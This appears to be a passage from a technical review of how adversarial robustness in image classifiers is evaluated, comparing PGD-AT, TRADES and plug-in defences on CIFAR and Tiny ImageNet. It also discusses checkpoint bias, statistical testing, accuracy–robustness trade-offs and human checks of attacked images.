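The PGD-AT networks of Gonçalves and colleagues have higher natural accuracy and lower robust accuracy than Wang's on every dataset. Networks trained past their most robust epoch show the same pattern. Gonçalves and colleagues first lowered the learning rate at epoch 75, which left 25 epochs for robust overfitting, compared with ten in Wang's schedule. This may explain the difference if they tested the final checkpoint.

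A weak baseline makes a new method look better. On CIFAR-100, the module from Gonçalves's group raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 21.26% to 24.36%, but Wang's plain PGD-AT network had already reached 25.02%. On CIFAR-10, the module reached 47.28%, half a point above Wang's PGD-AT network and 1.2 points below the PGD-AT baseline from Pang's group. The module might also improve a stronger baseline, but Gonçalves's group did not test it on one in these experiments.

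Copying scores from earlier papers causes similar problems. Wang and colleagues took the scores of nine methods from other publications for a comparison on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. One of them, MAIL, has 60.74% natural accuracy and 22.44% accuracy under AutoAttack. In another of their comparisons, on the very similar PreAct ResNet-18, MAIL has 46.50% and 16.70%. Changing the network can hardly explain a 14-point difference in natural accuracy. Two other methods, MMA and SOVR, have exactly the same scores in both comparisons, so some of the copied scores presumably came from a different network than the one named.

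### PGD-AT and TRADES on all three datasets

Comparisons are more reliable when one group trains every method with the same recipe. Wang and colleagues did this for PGD-AT and TRADES. The table gives their averages over three WideResNet-28-10 networks per method, in percent:

| Dataset | Training | Natural | PGD-10 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | 87.49 | 55.81 | 52.03 | 50.96 |
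| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 85.35 | 57.15 | 53.61 | 51.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT | 59.95 | 32.18 | 28.89 | 27.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 59.51 | 32.51 | 29.74 | 27.71 |
| Tiny ImageNet | PGD-AT | 47.79 | 23.97 | 21.48 | 20.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet | TRADES | 51.14 | 24.84 | 22.75 | 20.02 |

On Tiny ImageNet, TRADES leads by 0.87 points under PGD-10 but by only 0.02 under AutoAttack, or two images in 10,000. It leads by 1.27 points under C&W, so adding that test would not have revealed the near-tie. On CIFAR-10, its lead shrinks less, from 1.34 points under PGD-10 to 0.92 under AutoAttack.

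The order also depends on the network and the budget, so any claim that TRADES is more robust than PGD-AT, or the reverse, should specify both, along with the dataset. With ResNet-18, TRADES is 0.9 points ahead of PGD-AT under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but about half a point behind on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. With the same network and an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, TRADES is 0.4 points behind on CIFAR-10, but 0.9 points ahead on CIFAR-100 and 1.4 points ahead on Tiny ImageNet.

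### When PGD-20 and AutoAttack disagree

Gaps between PGD and AutoAttack results can be much larger when a defence changes the network itself. Gonçalves and colleagues compared eight plug-in methods, which researchers can add to a standard network and an existing training loss. CAS, a 2021 method, suppresses channels that seem to carry features an attacker can easily manipulate.

The proposed module, A3, computes a mask over the channels of a late layer and weakens each channel by multiplying it by a factor between 0 and 1. During training, it also produces an amplified version of the channels, with factors between 1 and 2. One loss term penalises the network if the weakened version has a higher cross-entropy on an attacked image than the amplified version. At test time, the network uses only the weakened version.

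The table gives some of their results for ResNet-18 with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Addition | Natural | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04 | 49.12 | 47.51 | 48.19 | 44.28 |
| CAS | 82.45 | 50.02 | 48.93 | 50.20 | 43.40 |
| FPCM | 85.51 | 49.92 | 48.22 | 49.44 | 46.14 |
| A3 | 84.37 | 58.66 | 57.01 | 52.33 | 47.28 |

CAS has an accuracy of 50.02% under PGD-20 and 43.40% under AutoAttack. It is more accurate than the unmodified network by 0.9 points under PGD-20 and 2.0 points under C&W, but less accurate by 0.9 points under AutoAttack. FPCM, a module that treats low and high frequencies separately, has almost the same accuracy as CAS under PGD-20 but is 2.7 points more accurate under AutoAttack.

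Gonçalves and colleagues tested CAS in 18 combinations of dataset, network and training loss. It raised accuracy under PGD-20 in ten of them but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack in every one. Random variation between training runs could hardly explain a drop in all 18.

A3 has an even wider gap of 11.4 points. It still beats the unmodified network, by 9.5 points under PGD-20 and 3.0 under AutoAttack. Increasing the PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowers its accuracy by less than two points, while changing to the C&W loss lowers it by more than six.

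Another of their tests separates the module's effect at test time from its effect on training. A network trained with A3 but tested with the module switched off had an accuracy of 51.56% under PGD-20 and 46.72% under AutoAttack. Switching the module on added 7.1 points under PGD-20 but only 0.6 under AutoAttack. Most of the reliable gain thus came from the changed training, and using the module at test time mainly made PGD less effective.

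Gonçalves and colleagues checked for three signs of gradient masking and found none. Longer attacks and larger budgets lowered accuracy, and the black-box attack in AutoAttack was weaker than the white-box ones. These checks cannot rule out a stronger attack designed for the module, so 47.28% remains an upper bound on robust accuracy.

### Best and final checkpoints

Researchers usually pick the "best" checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, by its accuracy under a fast attack such as PGD-10, because running AutoAttack after every epoch would take too long.

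Testing the final checkpoint instead can greatly change the gap between two methods. In Zhao's tests on Tiny ImageNet, DDG beats MART by 1.3 points under AutoAttack when both are tested at their best checkpoints. At the final checkpoints it leads by 6.7 points, because MART's accuracy has fallen from 15.53% to 9.26%. The smaller gap is more relevant to someone who can stop training early, and the larger one to someone who cannot monitor robustness during training. Zhao and colleagues report both, which lets readers separate a method's peak robustness from its resistance to robust overfitting.

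One model can score higher than another under PGD-10 but lower under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, DDG's best checkpoint scores 0.4 points higher than its final one under PGD-10 but 0.25 points lower under AutoAttack.

Choosing the checkpoint by its accuracy on the test images biases the reported accuracy upward. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally robust, but chance makes their measured accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The highest of the ten measurements is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value, so the reported accuracy is about 0.3 points too high. The bias is larger for methods whose accuracy varies more between epochs, so it can also affect how methods rank.

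Neither Wang's nor Zhao's group describes a separate set of images for choosing checkpoints. Holding out 1,000 training images for this gives only a rough estimate of accuracy, so the experimenter may pick a slightly worse checkpoint, but its test accuracy will be unbiased because the test images weren't used to choose it. Rice's group found a difference of only 0.2 points between choosing checkpoints on held-out images and choosing them on the test set. That is too small to explain large gains, but about as large as some of the improvements in recent tables.

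### Sampling error, paired tests and training seeds

A test set is a sample of all the photographs a classifier might receive. If the true accuracy under a given attack is p and the test set has n images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 50% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error is √(0.25/10,000) = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval is about ±1 point. At 20% accuracy, typical of Tiny ImageNet, the standard error is 0.4 points. The standard error covers only variation from the choice of images and does not account for adversarial examples that the attack missed.

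If two networks faced different test sets, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 0.7 points. In practice they face the same images, and many of these are easy or hard for both, so the difference is usually more precise. A paired test uses only the images on which the networks disagree. If b images are robust only for network A and c only for network B, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of approximately

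√(b + c)/n

Suppose defence A scores 50.5% and defence B scores 50.0% on the same 10,000 test images. If A alone withstands the attack on 250 images and B alone on 200, the standard error of the difference is √450/10,000, or 0.21 points. A's half-point lead is then more than twice its standard error and unlikely to be due to the choice of images. If the counts are instead 1,025 and 975, the lead is the same but its standard error is 0.45 points, so the result is inconclusive. Readers need the results for each image to distinguish these cases, because the published accuracies are the same in both.

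A paired test compares two trained networks, but a paper usually makes a claim about two training methods. The same method produces a different network with each seed, because the initial weights, batches, crops and attack starting points are random. In Wang's main comparison, the spread in accuracy under AutoAttack over three runs was between 0.08 and 0.42 points, depending on the method, dataset and network.

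Small differences between methods are hard to detect with only three runs each. If each method's results have a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 0.2 points. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so a t-test would need a difference of nearly 0.6 points to reach the usual 5% threshold. With ten runs per method, about 0.24 points would be enough.

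By this standard, chance variation between runs can't easily explain TRADES's CIFAR-10 lead in the cross-dataset table, but it could explain its leads under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Wang's own method, RAAT, scored 47.94% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Its lead over Cons-AT, the best of the four baselines at 47.72%, is also within the range of chance, but its 1.2-point lead over PGD-AT is outside that range.

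A comparison needs both a paired test across images and repeated training with different seeds. A paired test of one network per method can show a clear difference that reverses when the networks are retrained with another seed. Training a hundred networks per method would average out the variation between seeds, but every network would still be tested on the same 10,000 images, which may happen to favour one method. A complete analysis averages each image's result over the seeds, compares the methods image by image, and estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling both images and seeds.

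### Weighing natural against robust accuracy

One defence dominates another if it has higher natural accuracy and is at least as robust. It is then the better choice for anyone who cares only about these two accuracies. On Tiny ImageNet with the WideResNet, TRADES comes close to dominating PGD-AT, as its natural accuracy is 3.4 points higher and the two tie under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, neither method dominates, because TRADES has 0.9 points higher robust accuracy but 2.1 points lower natural accuracy.

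For one defence to dominate another, a single network has to do better on all the measures. Wang and colleagues take the better of their two variants in each column and report its gain over the best baseline. With the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the gain in natural accuracy comes from RAAT, at 87.54%, and the gain under AutoAttack from RAAT++, at 52.10%. RAAT++ has a natural accuracy of only 82.80%, so no single network achieved both gains. The gains are also relative percentages, so a lead of 0.22 points over TRADES appears as 0.42%.

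A trade-off curve helps when one method has higher natural accuracy and the other has higher robust accuracy. The experimenter trains each method with several settings and plots natural against robust accuracy. Suppose a new method reaches 84.5% natural accuracy and 49.0% accuracy under PGD-20. Compared with the TRADES network that Zhang's group trained with β = 5, it gains 2.8 points of natural accuracy and loses 1.6 points of robust accuracy. Their network with β = 2 had 85.2% natural and 48.2% robust accuracy, and their network with β = 3 had 83.8% and 49.7%. The new method lies almost exactly on the line between these two, so TRADES with a β between 2 and 3 would probably have given the same result.

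Such curves take many training runs, so most papers give only one setting per method. Some combine the two accuracies into a single score. Wang and colleagues use the ordinary mean and the Natural-Robustness Ratio (NRR), which is the harmonic mean:

NRR = 2 × natural × robust / (natural + robust)

The two scores can disagree. The table gives four of the methods from their CIFAR-100 comparison. The means are theirs, and the NRR follows from the formula:

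| Method | Natural | AutoAttack | Mean | NRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIL | 60.74 | 22.44 | 41.59 | 32.77 |
| HAT | 59.19 | 23.75 | 41.47 | 33.90 |
| RAAT | 58.53 | 25.65 | 42.09 | 35.67 |
| ADR | 56.54 | 26.42 | 41.48 | 36.01 |

None of these four dominates another. RAAT has the highest mean, but ADR has a higher NRR. Wang and colleagues give only the mean as a combined score for this comparison. Similarly, in their PreAct ResNet-18 comparison on CIFAR-10, KD+SWA has a higher mean than RPAT but a lower NRR.

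The mean has a simple interpretation. If a share q of all images is under attack, the expected accuracy is

(1 − q) × natural + q × robust

The ordinary mean sets q, the share of images under attack, to one half. This choice is arbitrary, because few applications would face attacks on half of their images and an attacker may concentrate on the images where an error does the most damage. Among the four methods, MAIL has the highest expected accuracy when q is below 41%, RAAT when it is between 41% and 72%, and ADR when it is above 72%.

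A network with no defence can also have a higher mean than a defended one. The ordinary CIFAR-100 network of Shafahi's group had 78.84% natural accuracy and 0% under PGD-20, for a mean of 39.4%. Two of the nine defences that Wang and colleagues copied from other papers had lower means, although Shafahi's network was much wider.

NRR avoids this problem because it is zero when robust accuracy is zero. But the weight it gives robust accuracy relative to natural accuracy changes from dataset to dataset. Near a given pair of scores, one point of robust accuracy counts as much as (natural/robust)² points of natural accuracy. For Wang's WideResNets trained with PGD-AT, that is about 3 natural points on CIFAR-10 and nearly 6 on Tiny ImageNet. These weights have no basis in how a classifier will be used. Readers can apply their own weights if a paper gives both accuracies for every network.

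### What each dataset adds

CIFAR-10 has the longest record of comparable results and the most networks on RobustBench. It also has 1,000 test images per class, which allows fairly precise comparisons of individual classes. At 50% accuracy, the standard error of one class's accuracy is 1.6 percentage points.

A method that works only with ten well-separated classes should do worse on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues compared their method with nine related ones on CIFAR-100 because they consider it closer to large-scale practice. They also cite a concern that CIFAR-10 may not be representative of training with SGD. RobustBench covers CIFAR-100 too, so researchers can compare a new result with those of networks that others have tested.

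Tiny ImageNet has larger images and more classes than the CIFAR datasets, and relying on PGD is riskier there. For Wang's ResNet-18 networks trained with PGD-AT, PGD-10 accuracy is four to five points higher than AutoAttack accuracy on each dataset. Because robust accuracy is lowest on Tiny ImageNet, the relative error is largest there. PGD-10 overestimates robust accuracy by 11% on CIFAR-10, 17% on CIFAR-100 and 27% on Tiny ImageNet. Claims about single classes are also much less certain on Tiny ImageNet, since it has only 50 validation images per class, which gives a standard error of 5.7 points at 20% accuracy.

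Wang and colleagues considered Tiny ImageNet for their comparison with related methods, but most of those papers give no results on it. RobustBench has no track for Tiny ImageNet, so nobody routinely runs the same attack on every network, collects stronger attacks on published defences or marks the networks that used outside data. Published results for MART with ResNet-18 range from 37% to 48% for natural accuracy and from 9% to 17% under AutoAttack, depending on the paper and the checkpoint. Until a shared test exists, the most dependable comparisons are between networks that one group trained with the same recipe and tested with AutoAttack.

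## Lost natural accuracy and images that people misread

Training on PGD examples lowered the natural accuracy of Mądry's wide network on CIFAR-10 by 7.9 points. Later methods have reduced this loss without removing it, and researchers disagree about whether any method could remove it. Better training might do so if the conflict between robustness and natural accuracy comes from the training, but it will not if the conflict is in the photographs themselves.

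### A task in which no classifier has both

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial task in which the two accuracies provably conflict. Each image belongs to class +1 or −1 and has two kinds of values:

- One strong value equals the class in 95% of images and has the opposite sign in the other 5%.
- Each of d weak values equals η times the class, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

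With d = 10,000 weak values and η = 0.03, a single weak value is almost useless, but averaging all of them reduces the noise to 0.01, a third of η. A classifier that uses only this average is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak value by 2η against the class, which moves the average from 0.03 to −0.03 and reduces accuracy to about 0.1%. The attacker cannot change the sign of the strong value, so a classifier that uses only that value has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

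No other classifier can get close to 100% on both measures either. Suppose one has 99% natural accuracy. The strong value is misleading in 5% of images, and the classifier is wrong on only 1% of all images, so it can be wrong on at most a fifth of the misleading ones. When an attacker shifts the weak values of an image whose strong value is correct, the result looks just like an image of the other class with a misleading strong value. The classifier assigns at least four fifths of such images to that other class, so it gets at most a fifth of the 95% right, which is 19% of all images. The remaining 5% don't raise this figure, because under attack all their values point to the wrong class.

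In general, if the strong value is correct with probability p and the natural error rate is δ, robust accuracy is at most

δ × p / (1 − p)

A classifier with 96% natural accuracy can reach at most 76% accuracy under attack, while one with 95% natural accuracy can reach at most 95%. More training data cannot raise these limits, because they follow from the task. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, for a standard type of linear classifier, ordinary training on this task gives more than 99% natural accuracy and less than 1% accuracy under attack. Adversarial training gives 95% for both.

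The example proves that a conflict is possible, but not that photographs resemble this task. Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers that distinguish the digits 5 and 7. Classifiers with ordinary training used even pixels that were only weakly related to the label, while those with robust training ignored them. Adding more of these pixels raised natural accuracy and lowered robustness. This fits the theory, but a linear classifier of digits differs greatly from a deep network for photographs. They also acknowledge that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier may exist for a particular benchmark. Even then, networks might lose accuracy under robust training if their high scores depend on patterns that an attacker can change.

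### Photographs of different classes are far apart

Two classes certainly conflict if the same altered image could have come from a photograph of either. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this happens in real datasets. If two photographs are more than 2ε apart, no image lies within ε of both, so for a budget of 8 levels the photographs must be more than 16 levels apart. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ distance, or 54 levels, and the smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class is 56 levels.

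They found similar separation in MNIST, in a dataset of house numbers and in a subset of ImageNet, apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images. They did not measure it in CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet.

They then proved that if the classes are separated, there is a classifier with perfect natural and robust accuracy. This classifier measures the distance from an image to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. For example, an attacked photograph of a cat is at most 8 levels from a cat. If the classes are 54 levels apart, the attacked photograph is at least 46 levels from any other class, so the classifier still picks "cat".

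Building this classifier requires every image that each class could contain. A programmer has only the training images, and a new photograph of a cat may be closer to a training image of a dog than to any training image of a cat. The proof therefore shows that a suitable classifier exists, but not that anyone can train it. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that distances between the images in a dataset do not guarantee perfect accuracy on all photographs.

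The distance test is also easy to pass, because ℓ∞ distance is the largest of 3,072 differences, and two different photographs are usually far apart whatever they show. Even images from the artificial task would pass. In a sample of 50,000 with the settings above, any two images from different classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one value, while 2ε is only 0.12. Yet no classifier for that task is both highly accurate and highly robust. Yang and colleagues correctly object that the task's classes are not truly separated, because random noise has no upper limit, but a finite sample would not reveal this. Their measurements therefore rule out overlap between the photographs in these datasets, but not the kind of conflict between accuracy and robustness that Tsipras and colleagues describe.

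Their training experiments are more informative. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent, with PGD-10 as the attack. The training figures follow from the test accuracies and the gaps they report:

| Training | Natural, training images | Natural, test images | PGD-10, training images | PGD-10, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0 | 93.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD-AT | 99.8 | 83.5 | 93.5 | 43.5 |
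| TRADES, β = 6 | 98.9 | 84.5 | 91.2 | 48.6 |
| TRADES, β = 6, with dropout | 96.6 | 84.7 | 78.8 | 52.3 |

The robust networks have high natural and robust accuracy on their training images but lose most of that accuracy on new ones. Memorisation could produce the same result, so this alone doesn't settle the dispute. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy and improved both test accuracies for TRADES. With PGD-AT, it raised natural accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4. Even with dropout, natural accuracy remained about nine points below that of the ordinary network.

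Training on generated images has since raised natural accuracy much further, to 93% for robust WideResNets and almost 96% for a vision transformer. Much of the early loss of natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 was therefore avoidable, although ordinary networks might also improve with the same data and computation.

*Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* argues that natural accuracy falls partly because networks fit implausible adversarial images, which distorts the class boundary. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average adversarial change was at an angle of 74° to the estimated surface of natural photographs, so it led mostly away from plausible images. Leaving the implausible images out of training, as the paper's TART method does, may reduce robustness.

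### The loss in published networks

Papers on defences rarely report how accurate the same network is after ordinary training. A reader who sees 84% natural accuracy can't tell whether the defence cost two points or ten. In VanillaBench, Bunzel compared 186 RobustBench networks with ordinary ones. The table gives the average loss of natural accuracy in percentage points, with the number of networks behind each matched average in brackets:

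| Track | Mean natural accuracy (%) | Loss against best ordinary network | Loss against matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 87.49 | 12.01 | 7.59 (96) | 7.92 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 91.79 | 7.71 | 3.50 (20) | 4.04 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66.61 | 29.47 | 17.47 (38) | 13.96 (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 73.12 | 17.88 | 8.52 (30) | 8.52 (30) |

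The best ordinary networks often have a different design, so comparing robust networks with matched ordinary ones better isolates the effect of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust networks make about two and a half times as many mistakes on unaltered images as the matched ordinary ones.

Many architectures have no published accuracy after ordinary training, so Bunzel used a proxy, a related architecture with a known accuracy, for 94 of the 184 matches. For example, WideResNet-40-8, with 95.34% on CIFAR-10, is the proxy for the much larger WideResNet-70-16. This probably slightly understates the loss of natural accuracy, because even WideResNet-28-10 reaches 96.0%.

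The CIFAR-100 proxies seem to contain an error. The most robust CIFAR-100 network, a WideResNet-70-16, has 75.13% natural accuracy and a listed loss of 20.21 points. This implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%, which is the proxy's accuracy on CIFAR-10. WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the loss 5.6 points. The average loss of 13.96 points from exact matches is therefore safer to use than 17.47, although it covers only ten networks.

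Some figure captions in the paper also contradict its tables. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% natural accuracy, which cannot be right when the average is 87.49%.

The averages include networks from as early as 2018, so they overstate the loss in the best recent ones. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 have a mean natural accuracy of 93.65%, about two points below an ordinary WideResNet-28-10. The ten most robust on CIFAR-100 have a mean of 74.87%, about six points below. The comparison is uneven because many of the robust networks are larger or were trained on extra images.

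Two networks, one on the ℓ2 track and one on ImageNet, have natural accuracy about 0.4 points higher than their matched references. The ℓ2 comparison relies on a proxy. For ImageNet, Bunzel chose reference networks trained with an original recipe instead of a later, improved one. Neither case is good evidence that a network can be made robust without losing natural accuracy.

### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

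The CIFAR-10 network with the smallest loss against the best ordinary one at 8/255 is MixedNUTS, a 2024 defence by Yatong Bai and colleagues. Bunzel gives a loss of 4.27 points, which corresponds to a natural accuracy of 95.23%. MixedNUTS combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. The simplest way to do this is to average their probabilities:

p = α p_robust + (1 − α) p_ordinary

Suppose α is 0.6 and the image is an unaltered photograph of a cat. The robust classifier misclassifies it as a dog, giving dog 50% and cat 40%, while the ordinary classifier gives cat 95% and dog 5%. The mixture gives cat 62% and dog 32%, so adding the ordinary classifier corrects the mistake.

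Now an attack makes the ordinary classifier give dog 100%. If the robust classifier still gives cat 90% and dog 5%, the mixture gives cat 54% and dog 43%, and the attack fails. If the robust classifier gives cat only 60% and dog 30%, the mixture gives dog 58% and the attack succeeds.

Mixing therefore works best if the robust classifier is more confident when it correctly classifies an attacked image than when it misclassifies an unaltered one. According to its title, MixedNUTS mixes the classifiers nonlinearly and without training. A nonlinear step could widen this difference in confidence without changing either network.

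A mixture is harder to evaluate than a single network. The attack has to target the combined output, but the ordinary classifier's gradients may dominate the search even after the attack has fooled that classifier. Xie's group found that AutoAttack overestimated the accuracy of a leaderboard defence listed as "Mixing", presumably a mixture of this kind, by far more than that of the other networks they tested. This may be a sign of the same problem.

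The matched comparison also becomes much less meaningful. The smallest matched loss on this track, 0.11 points, is the difference between MixedNUTS and the 95.34% proxy, but the ordinary classifier in the mixture may be far more accurate than that proxy. It would be better to measure how much natural accuracy the mixture loses relative to its own ordinary classifier.

### When the attack changes what people see

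Robust accuracy counts an answer as correct only if it matches the original label. This assumes that a change of up to 8 levels never turns an image into something else. Bartoldson and colleagues tested the assumption on their best network, which had 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. They asked three members of their research team and GPT-4 to classify the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that the network got wrong, and to rate their confidence in each answer as low or high. The three people then classified the original versions.

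GPT-4 classified 44% of the attacked images correctly, and the human participants averaged about 64%. Their average accuracy was 25% lower than on the original images, so difficult photographs explain only part of their errors.

The group called an image valid if at least two of the four answers were correct, or if one person answered correctly with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. For example, an attacked image of a horse could look like a dog. The remaining invalid images showed no clear object.

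| | All 10,000 images (%) | 9,273 valid images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71 | 79.49 |
| Estimated human accuracy | 90.46 | 96.46 |

The network's 7,371 correct answers are the same in both columns. Its score rises only because the total is smaller.

The estimate of 90.46% assumes that people would correctly classify all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. If they misread 2% of those, the estimate would fall to about 89%. The estimate also covers only images designed to fool a network, not images designed to fool people.

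Three people are too few to show how much human judgements vary, even though they looked at every image the network got wrong. They were on the research team and knew CIFAR-10 well, which may have raised their accuracy. They also knew the images were perturbed, so they may have expected invalid ones, which could have lowered it. Independent participants who saw attacked and unaltered images in random order would give a more reliable estimate. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that the group was small and published some of the images as an online quiz. Their scaling laws predict a similar ceiling of about 90%, but both estimates are so uncertain that the agreement could be a coincidence.

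The corrected network score is biased upward because the group searched for invalid images only among the network's mistakes, and removing mistakes can only raise the score. The bias is probably small. If 2% of the images the network classified correctly were also invalid, the score would be 79.2% instead of 79.5%.

A list of invalid images from one network can't simply be reused for another, because the attack depends on each network's gradients. Tsipras and colleagues found that large adversarial changes looked like noise when made to fool ordinary networks, but produced recognisable features of another class when made to fool robust ones. Invalid images may therefore become more common as networks become more robust. The 79.49% score is not comparable with leaderboard scores that include every image.

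Invalid images may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looks like a dog, or a blend of the two, after the weaker ten-step attack used in training. Adversarial training would still teach the network to call it a horse. If this happens often, it could account for some of the lost natural accuracy, but one example doesn't show how often it does. The example also shows a limit of the distance measurements. No dog in CIFAR-10 is within 54 levels of a horse, but an attack can make a horse look like a dog while staying within 8 levels of the original image.

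### Changes outside the ℓ∞ budget

A change of 8 levels is enough to alter what some images show, but the budget also excludes many changes that people would hardly notice. Adding 10 levels to every pixel value makes a photograph slightly brighter. Shifting it by one pixel can change values at a sharp edge by more than 200 levels. Tsipras and colleagues list rotations, shifts and smooth deformations as other possible attacks, and say the right set of changes depends on the application.

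Accuracy at 8/255 also gives little information about accuracy at larger budgets. In tests by Mosbach's group, the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network lost most of its accuracy at 16/255.

Maini and colleagues tested how well robustness carries over between ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of all the changes. Their budget of 12, on the 0-to-1 scale, allows an attacker to change 12 colour values across their full range or all 3,072 values by about one level each. They trained PreAct ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked the first 1,000 test images with many gradient-based and gradient-free methods. Accuracies are in percent, and an image counts as robust in the last column only if every attack of all three kinds failed:

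| Attack in training | Natural | ℓ∞, 0.03 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| ℓ2 | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| ℓ1 | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| All three, combined by MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

The network trained against ℓ∞ attacks resists ℓ2 attacks of this size fairly well, but it misclassifies two thirds of the images that withstand ℓ∞ attacks when the attacker can also use ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. With 1,000 images, the sampling error is only one or two percentage points, too small to explain this drop. The network trained against ℓ1 attacks is weak even against ℓ1 attacks. It resists the PGD version reasonably well but fails against methods that use only the predicted label, which suggests gradient masking.

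Multi steepest descent (MSD), the method in the last row, modifies PGD for training. At each step it computes one candidate change for each of the three budgets, projects each onto its own allowed set, and keeps the one with the highest loss. Compared with ℓ∞ training, MSD raised accuracy against all three kinds of attack from 15.6% to 47.0%, but lowered natural accuracy by 2.2 points and accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks by 2.7 points. Even the combined budgets exclude the brighter photograph above, because adding 10 levels to every value exceeds all three limits.
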